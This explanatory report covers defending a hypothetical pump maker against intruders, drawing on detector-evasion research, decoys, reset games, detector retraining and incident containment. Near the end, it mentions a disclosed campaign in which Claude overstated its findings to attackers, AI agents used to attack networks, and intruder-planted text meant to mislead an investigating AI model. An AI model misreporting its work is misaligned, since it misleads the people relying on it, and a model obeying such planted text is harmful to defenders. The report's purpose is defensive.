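In a mimicry attack, an intruder imitates normal activity so that an anomaly detector doesn't flag it. Mukherjee, Wiedemeier and colleagues (2023), in *Evading Provenance-Based ML Detectors with Adversarial System Actions*, credit Wagner and Soto (2002) with an early account of such attacks. Wagner had asked whether malicious actions differ from ordinary ones. If they don't, a detector can't separate them however much data it learns from.

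Researchers hoped that provenance graphs would make mimicry harder, because an intruder would have to imitate the connections between actions as well as the actions. In 2023, Goyal and colleagues reported evading every graph detector they tested, with a 100% success rate on public datasets, without changing the underlying attack. They also showed that their approach was feasible in live attacks. *SoK* (2026), a review of intrusion detection on individual computers, combines their results with those of Uetz and colleagues on Sigma rules and concludes that neither learned detectors nor written rules were inherently robust in the settings tested.

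Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MirGuard*, responded with a detector that also trains on altered copies of the graph, so that changes to a program's surroundings should affect its verdict less. They compared it with three older detectors, with and without manipulation of the graph. The table gives precision for the heaviest version of one manipulation:

| Detector | Precision without manipulation | Precision with manipulation |
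|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace | 90% | 31% |
| MAGIC | 94% | 33% |
| FLASH | 95% | 59% |
| MirGuard | 98% | 86% |

The study's other scores let readers calculate the share of malicious nodes each detector found, which precision doesn't measure. With the manipulation, MirGuard still found about 91% and FLASH about 74%. For ThreaTrace and MAGIC, the calculation gives more than 100%, so at least one of the published scores for each must be wrong.

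MirGuard probably resists these manipulations better than the older detectors. But it was trained and tested on the same general kind of changes, and Sang and colleagues did not design an attack specifically against it. The results are therefore closer to a replay of known attacks than to a test against an adaptive attacker. The study also used ThreaTrace's labels, which mark thousands of nodes as malicious where Jiang and colleagues found dozens.

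Two newer papers test their systems against Goyal and colleagues' attack. *ProvAgent* (2026) reports stable results. Its system learns what each kind of program normally does, so harmless activity that is unusual for a program can make that program look more suspicious. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* reports only a modest drop in its score. Both used an existing attack, so their results have the same limitation as MirGuard's.

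Moon and colleagues warn that a test may record a detection even though the detector missed the original attack. This can happen when an intruder adds activity to a malicious program and the detector reacts to the addition. The alert would still help a defender, but an intruder who noticed the problem could leave the addition out.

An intruder who mimics normal activity leaves accurate logs, because the recorded actions really happened. CISA recommends keeping a separate copy of the logs, which protects against an intruder who deletes or falsifies records but doesn't make a disguised attack easier to recognise. A group that has spent a year on a network has had plenty of time to learn what is normal there.

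### Decoys

A decoy avoids much of the base-rate problem, because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to touch it. The pump maker could create a folder of convincing but worthless drawings, or a document containing the password to an unused account. Anyone who signs in with that password has read the document.

How well decoys work depends on how much the intruder explores. Suppose the design server has 100 folders, five of which are decoys (invented figures). An intruder who opens 20 folders at random has a 68% chance of touching a decoy, while one who opens only three has a 14% chance. An intruder who already knows which project to steal may never touch one. Decoys should therefore work better against an agent that tries everything it finds than against a patient spy with a precise assignment. For the same reason, an untouched decoy is only weak evidence that the network is clean.

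Decoys cause some false alarms. Curious employees may open them, and the backup program opens every folder each night. The company would have to exclude that program from the alerts, and an intruder who controlled the backup account could then read the decoys without setting one off. The company also has to keep the list of decoys out of ordinary email and shared folders, since groups like Warp Panda read both.

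The pump maker can start with decoys and with outgoing traffic from its storage devices and firewalls, because both should produce few enough alerts for a small team to read. Before buying a graph detector, it should run one on its own logs for several weeks while its test team carries out an intrusion. It can then count how many alerts an analyst would have to open before reaching the first real one.

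## Deciding how often to reset defences and how fast to contain an intruder

Every kind of monitoring misses some intruders, so the pump maker may lose control of a password or a server without knowing it. The company can limit the damage by replacing passwords, keys and machines regularly, even when nothing looks wrong. When it finds an intruder, it has to choose between acting at once and first finding out how far the intruder has got.

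### A game of secret takeovers

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models the choice of how often to reset as a game. A defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a password or a server, and either can take it at any time by making a move. The attacker moves by breaking in, and the defender moves by resetting the resource, for example by changing the password or rebuilding the server. Neither side notices when it loses the resource, and each finds out who held it only by moving again. Each side's score is the share of time it holds the resource, minus a penalty for its moves.

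In the simplest version, both sides move at fixed intervals from random starting points. The slower side then holds the resource for a share of the time equal to

faster side's period ÷ (2 × slower side's period)

Suppose the pump maker rebuilds a server every 7 days and an intruder breaks in every 28 days. The chance of a break-in in any given week is 7 in 28, or 25%. On average, the break-in comes halfway through the week, so the intruder holds the server for half of that week and 12.5% of the time overall. If the intruder instead breaks in every day, the company keeps the server for an average of only half a day after each weekly rebuild. That is about 7% of the time, which leaves the intruder in control for about 93%.

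Rebuilding twice a week would halve the first intruder's share to about 6% and reduce the second's to about 86%. The company gains six or seven percentage points of time in each case, but the second intruder would still hold the server for most of the week.

### Making a break-in unprofitable

The company can also try to make the intruder give up. Suppose a break-in costs the intruder as much as ten days of control are worth. If the company resets every 19 days, an intruder who can't predict the resets keeps the server for at most 9.5 days per break-in on average, which is worth less than the break-in costs. An intruder who can see each reset and return immediately keeps the server for the whole interval between resets, so the company would have to reset more often than every ten days.

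The company has to be able to afford this. If a reset costs the company as much as a break-in costs the intruder, and both choose their best fixed interval, each controls the resource half the time. Neither gains anything, because each side spends as much on its moves as its control is worth. If a break-in costs four times as much as a reset, the intruder's share falls to an eighth, so the company benefits from making resets cheaper. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* therefore recommends virtual machines, which a company can restore from a clean copy in a couple of minutes, while a physical machine needs wiping and reinstalling. It also suggests splitting a secret between several servers, so that an intruder has to break into all of them.

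### When a regular schedule helps the intruder

A fixed schedule works badly against an intruder who learns it. The table shows the model's estimate of the intruder's share of the time under weekly resets. In the last column, the company resets once a week on average, with the same chance of a reset each day regardless of when the last one was.

| Intruder returns | Exactly weekly resets, intruder can't predict them | Exactly weekly resets, intruder returns just after one | Random resets |
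|---|---|---|---|
| Every 28 days | 12.5% | 25% | 24.5% |
| Every 7 days | 50% | Almost 100% | 63% |
| Every day | 93% | Almost 100% | 93% |

Random resets help most against the informed intruder who returns once a week. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that such an intruder gains nothing from knowing when the last random reset happened, and can do no better than return at regular intervals. But random resets leave some long gaps, so they are worse than regular ones against an intruder who couldn't predict a regular schedule. In the researchers' experiments, the defender did better by waiting a fixed time after each reset and then a random time before the next.

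An intruder can usually tell when somebody has changed a stolen password, because it stops working. Bowers and colleagues therefore criticise the common rule that staff change passwords every 90 days, and recommend random intervals. In their example, which uses illustrative figures, a reset costs $17 in help-desk time and control of an email account is worth $2 a day to either side. If getting the password costs the intruder $10, the company's best random schedule averages 116 days between resets, and the intruder still holds the account about 85% of the time. If it costs $20, random resets averaging ten days apart would make the intruder give up, but the company would be spending $1.70 a day to protect an account worth $2 a day.

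Regular changes have another problem when people choose the passwords. In the FlipIt model, a reset shuts the intruder out, but someone who has to change "Summer26" may well choose "Autumn26", which the intruder could guess. In its current guidelines, NIST tells organisations not to require periodic password changes, but to force a change when there is evidence that a password has been stolen. FlipIt is a better guide to credentials that software generates, such as the keys that programs use to sign in to each other.

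Bowers and colleagues imagine a company with 10,000 keys. Stealing them all costs a criminal $10,000, and each key is worth $4 a year to the criminal, so the theft takes three months to pay for itself. If the company replaces every key slightly more often than every three months, the criminal can't make a profit. At $1 per replacement, this costs about $4 per key per year and prevents a loss of $200.

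The result depends on how much the intruder values each key. If a government valued each key at $400 a year, it would recover the cost of stealing one in about 22 hours. The company would have to replace each key more than 400 times a year, which would cost more than the $200 it was trying to save.

### What FlipIt leaves out

The game has only one resource, and a player controls either all of it or none of it. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which extends the game to insiders, makes this all-or-nothing control explicit. Laszka, Horvath and colleagues (2014) object in *FlipThem* that real systems usually have several resources. An intruder on two of the pump maker's servers could use one to retake the other soon after a rebuild, so a defender who schedules each server's rebuilds separately would overestimate the protection.

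A reset can't undo a theft. With weekly rebuilds and a break-in at a random moment, the intruder has a 71% chance of staying more than two days and a better than 99% chance of staying more than an hour. If an hour is enough to copy the drawings, the 12.5% figure is irrelevant. Van Dijk and colleagues say the game suits attackers who want lasting control rather than a one-time mission, so it fits Volt Typhoon better than a group that wants one set of drawings.

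The game also assumes that every reset works. If the pump maker rebuilds a server from a copy with the same flaw, the intruder can easily break in again. Rebuilding a server but keeping the old administrator password leaves a way back in, and changing the password on a server the intruder still controls may reveal the new one. The company should rebuild the machine from a clean, patched copy and replace its credentials as part of the same job. It should send the logs elsewhere first, because a weekly rebuild would otherwise erase the evidence of each break-in.

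The pump maker can use the formula to decide where to spend money, but not to calculate an exact schedule, because it doesn't know how often an intruder would return. Automating the rebuild of internet-facing servers, which are the easiest for an intruder to retake, would make each reset cheap.

### Why learned detectors get worse

A detector trained with machine learning also needs resetting, even if nobody attacks it directly, because the malware and harmless programs it must tell apart both change over time.

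Researchers underestimated this problem for years because of how they tested detectors. *TESSERACT* (2019), by Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, examined Android malware detectors with published F1 scores as high as 0.99 out of 1. The F1 score combines precision with the share of malware found. Many of the tests had mixed old and new apps at random, so a detector could train on apps newer than the malware it was tested on. Some tests also contained an unrealistic share of malware. Using about 129,000 apps from a three-year period, Pendlebury's team trained three detectors on older apps and tested them on newer ones, with a realistic share of malware. The scores were much lower and tended to fall over time.

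In a later study, *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a detector on a year of apps, and its F1 score dropped from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. A detector with that score might find 76% of malware and be right in 76% of its alerts. Both studies are about Android apps, so a detector that monitors behaviour on the pump maker's network could decline faster or more slowly.

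### Retraining on a schedule or when performance drops

Suppose a new detector finds 95% of malware, and its detection rate falls by four percentage points a month (invented figures). It finds 93% on average if the company retrains it every month, but only 83% if the company retrains it every six months. A fixed retraining schedule is easy to plan and doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, but the company will sometimes retrain when little has changed, or respond too slowly to a large change.

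The company can't reliably retrain the detector when performance drops, because it can't measure performance properly. If 100 malicious files arrive, the detector catches 60, and staff later discover 10 of the others, the company will calculate a detection rate of 60 out of 70, or 86%, when the true rate is 60%. A rule to retrain below 80% would not trigger retraining, because the calculation leaves out the 30 files that nobody found. A persistent intruder's files are especially likely to be among those missed files.

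The company can avoid this problem by regularly testing the detector on recent malware from elsewhere and on new variants from its own test team. It can also watch for a rise in the number of files the detector classifies with low confidence, although a harmless software update can cause that too. It makes sense to retrain the detector on a schedule, and sooner if it does poorly on one of these tests.

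Someone also has to decide which new examples are malicious. Chen and colleagues had analysts label only a selection of apps, chosen by how unfamiliar they were to the detector. Compared with the best earlier method of this kind, theirs reduced missed malware from 14% to 9% and false alarms from 0.86% to 0.48%.

Whether a detector is retrained on a schedule or after its performance drops, it may learn from an intruder's activity. Suppose the pump maker replaces its fixed limit of 500 drawings an hour with one that software resets every month to one and a half times the previous month's highest hourly count. Designers never open more than 300 an hour, so the limit should be 450. If an undiscovered intruder copied 440 drawings in an hour last month, the new limit is 660, and the intruder can copy even faster without exceeding it. Retraining after a drop in performance can be riskier than retraining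 on a schedule, because an intruder may have caused the drop, and the newest data would then include the intruder's activity.

The company can reduce this risk by keeping some data from a period it has investigated thoroughly. Before putting a retrained detector into service, staff should compare it with the old one on that data and on the test team's attacks. If the new version misses something the old one caught, they should find out why before switching. A limit that rises by almost half in a month, as in the example, should also need a person's approval.

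### Deciding beforehand who may isolate what

Containment means stopping an intruder from going further, usually by cutting off machines and accounts. It goes wrong if the analyst on duty has no authority to disconnect a server, or disconnects it without knowing what depends on it. CISA's alert of 30 November 2026 advises organisations to name people who may carry out containment actions that managers have already approved and staff have tested. It also advises them to rehearse their plans for incidents that involve agentic frameworks, including stolen identities and exposed passwords or keys.

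Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, reports on Countershift, a six-step approach that the FBI publicised a day later. Louis Eichenbaum, of the security firm ColorTokens, took from it the same point, to decide in advance who has the authority to act and give them the means. Harry Thomas, of the security firm Frenos, described the person at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. Nobody should have to work that out during an incident. The pump maker's list might look like this:

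| Action | Who may order it | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | Any analyst on duty | A spare laptop for its user |
| Disable an employee's account and end its open sessions | Any analyst on duty | A way to reach the employee by phone |
| Disconnect the design server | The head of IT or a named deputy | An offline copy of current projects |
| Cut the remote connections to customers' pumps | The operations director or a named deputy | A tested way for crews to run the pumps without them |

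The company needs the deputies because intruders also act outside office hours. It should also keep the list and its phone numbers somewhere an intruder can't read or delete them.

### Preserving evidence and finding every foothold

After isolating a machine, responders should preserve the evidence on it. Isolating a computer from the network is usually better than switching it off, which erases its memory. Memory may be the only place to find a program that was never written to disk. CISA advises teams to practise collecting memory, disk images, files and the diagnostic bundles that some appliances produce. Teams should also practise on firewalls and storage devices, because few administrators have ever copied evidence from one.

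Investigators use this evidence to find the intruder's other footholds. They search other machines for the same files, accounts and connections, then trace what the intruder did from each compromised machine. An investigation that stops at the first foothold will probably fail against intruders who keep others in reserve, as those using BRICKSTORM did.

The company then evicts the intruder everywhere at once by disconnecting every compromised machine, disabling the stolen accounts, replacing the credentials that the intruder could have read and closing the original way in. It also has to end open sessions, because changing a password doesn't always sign out someone who is already signed in. Staff should plan the eviction by phone or on a separate system, since the intruder may be reading their email. For months afterwards, they should watch closely for the intruder's return.

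### What happened at Barracuda's customers

Barracuda Networks makes an appliance that filters a company's email. From October 2022, a group that Mandiant calls UNC4841 and links to China used a previously unknown flaw to break into these appliances in many countries. Barracuda learned of unusual traffic about seven months later, on 18 May 2023. It identified the flaw the next day, sent out a patch on 20 May, and then released a script to contain the intruders.

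Mandiant, which investigated the case, reported that the group quickly changed its malware and added new ways to stay on the appliances. Between 22 and 24 May, it also stepped up its attacks on victims in at least 16 countries. Mandiant found no appliances newly compromised through the flaw after the patch was released. But a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, and once the repairs visibly began, the group knew it had to act.

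Barracuda then advised customers to replace compromised appliances regardless of which patches they had installed. Mandiant later described a second wave, beginning in early June, in which the group installed a backdoor on selected victims' appliances. The backdoor could survive in an appliance's saved settings, so a customer who loaded those settings onto a clean replacement could infect it too.

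The case is strong evidence that a capable group uses the time between a partial repair and a complete one, but weaker evidence that Barracuda should have waited. The company couldn't have coordinated a secret eviction with all its customers, and every day without a patch would have left more of them open to attack. A single company that finds an intruder on its own network has more control over the timing.

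### Waiting for the full picture or acting within minutes

Suppose an intruder has three footholds. On the first day, the company has a 60% chance of finding each one, so it has a 22% chance of finding all three (0.6³). After three days of investigation, the chance for each has risen to 90%, and the chance of finding all three is 73%. If the company evicts the intruder on the first day, it will probably miss a foothold that the intruder can use to return, and the intruder will know it has been detected. These figures are invented and assume that finding one foothold doesn't help to find the others, though it usually does.

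Waiting three more days to contain a spy often does little extra harm. If the intruder has already been inside for 393 days, the average for BRICKSTORM, the delay lengthens the stay by less than 1%. But those three days could be the most damaging of the intrusion if the spy has not yet found what they were looking for.

Waiting to contain a ransomware crew is much harder to justify, because the delay puts the backups at risk. AI agents strengthen the case for speed, since some have gained administrator privileges in under three hours. Such an agent might finish its attack before investigators understood the full extent of the intrusion.

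The company can protect its most important systems and data before it fully contains the intruder, while the investigation continues. It can take the backups offline and restrict outgoing traffic from the design server within minutes. Isolating one infected laptop reveals little to the intruder, because companies do that every week. An intruder may notice stronger measures, but the protection is sometimes worth that risk.

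The pump maker should also limit how long it waits. It could let an investigation delay eviction for at most three days, and evict the intruder immediately if they touch a backup, start copying drawings in bulk or reach the connections to customers' pumps. When it can't tell whether the intruder is a criminal or a spy, it should act quickly, because losing the backups could put it out of business. It can then assume that the first eviction was incomplete and keep looking.

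### What CISA and the NCSC advised about exposure

Containment is easier if the intruder has fewer ways in and can reach less. In its November alert, CISA first urges organisations to reduce their exposure by removing systems from the internet where they can, patching promptly, starting with the highest-risk flaws, and requiring a second sign-in step that resists phishing. Organisations should also disable older sign-in methods that bypass this step, give accounts and programs only the permissions they need, and divide their networks so that a break-in stays in one part. CISA says that public-facing appliances should be able to reach only the internal systems they need for their work, which would make a firewall a much less useful place for an intruder to hide.

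In June 2026, a binding CISA directive cut the deadline for patching the highest-risk flaws to three days. Sophos points out that this is little time when attackers move quickly. Attackers exploited a flaw in Ivanti Sentry within 24 hours of a proof of concept being published, and one in the AI software LiteLLM within 36 hours. An organisation that patched on the third day would have met the deadline but still been exposed to both attacks. When an organisation can't patch immediately, CISA suggests taking the system offline or adding other protection.

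The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which dealt with the agentic attacks it had seen since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency said none of the weaknesses were new, and that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. A forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes. The agency also said the attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that future frameworks might be stealthier.

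NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) came out a week later, on 1 December. Two AI models had just solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, one with no deliberately planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the agency's advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours.

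The two posts are consistent if the first describes what attackers have been doing and the second what the strongest models can do. Good practice stops an attacker who relies on weak passwords and old flaws, but it may not stop one who can find new flaws with little effort. Removing a system from the internet helps against both. The pump maker should therefore start by listing every system it exposes to the internet, and take down any that nobody can justify. It should also decide in advance who can approve an urgent patch at a weekend, because it can't patch a server within hours if restarting it requires several meetings.

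### AI in investigation

Defenders have AI too, and it seems most useful for investigation. Sophos reports that reasoning models reduce hours of an analyst's work to minutes when an attack follows a known pattern. It also says they don't replace the systems that find one threat among billions of events, which rely on a baseline of normal activity for each network. Sophos sells security services, so it benefits from the claim about saving time. Its claim about detection fits the base-rate problem, since a model that only investigates alerts will miss any attack that doesn't trigger one.

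Faster investigation would ease the trade-off between waiting and acting. If a model can check 400 computers for a second foothold in an hour, the company may be able to evict the intruder everywhere on the same day. But the model's findings have to be accurate. In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed, Claude overstated its findings to the attackers using it, and a defender's model could make the same mistake.

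An investigating model also reads emails, file names and commands that the intruder may have written, and these could include text meant to mislead it. The pump maker can test a model on incidents the company has already solved, including some with planted misleading text, and count how many footholds the model misses. Until the model does well on these tests, a person should check its conclusion before the company declares a machine clean.

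### Automatic blocking and wrongful shutdowns

In July 2026, Futurescot reported the NCSC's vision of AI agents that would detect and contain breaches at machine speed. By September the agency was stressing the obstacles. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, quotes a maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. Software can disconnect the pump maker's design server in a second, but somebody has to accept the lost work if the software was wrong. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon expects attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep pace. Chismon also thought ideas for autonomous defence were not yet mature enough to rely on.

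Automatic blocking caused serious damage long before anyone used language models for it. In April 2010, a McAfee antivirus update wrongly flagged an essential part of Windows XP as malware, and many of the affected computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, though the cause was not a mistaken block. Both cases show how far an error can spread when the same instruction goes to every machine at once.

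The company can calculate how sure it needs to be before software acts without asking. If isolating a harmless machine costs c, and isolating a compromised one prevents a loss of L, isolation is worthwhile on average when the probability of a real intrusion is above

c ÷ (c + L)

| Machine (all figures invented) | Cost if wrong (c) | Loss prevented if right (L) | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
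| A designer's laptop | $200 | $20,000 | 1% |
| The design server | $20,000 | $180,000 | 10% |
| The server connected to customers' pumps | $500,000 | $500,000 | 50% |

Automatic isolation is therefore easiest to justify for laptops, but even there the formula can mislead if the company applies it to each alert separately. In the earlier example, a detector raised 1,000 false alarms and about 10 real alerts a day, so about 1% of its alerts were real, close to the minimum that justifies isolating a laptop. If the false alarms fell randomly on the pump maker's 400 computers, isolating a computer after every alert would disconnect about 92% of them on an ordinary day. The lost work adds up across the company, while the 10 real alerts may all come from a single intrusion. Requiring two independent detectors to agree would reduce wrongful isolations to about one a day.

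An intruder could also set off the automatic block to shut down part of the company or hide a real attack among the interruptions. The lockouts in Storm-0940's campaign presumably had a similar side effect, shutting out the accounts' owners too. The pump maker should limit how many machines the software can isolate in an hour without a person's approval, and give staff a quick way to reverse a mistake.

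The company can find out how often this would happen on its own network by running a trial like the one for a graph detector, with the software set to record what it would have isolated without isolating anything. A vendor's error rate can't substitute for that trial. If the software would have caught the test team and disconnected only a few harmless laptops, it can be allowed to isolate laptops automatically. The company can leave decisions about servers to somebody on call who has the authority to disconnect them.
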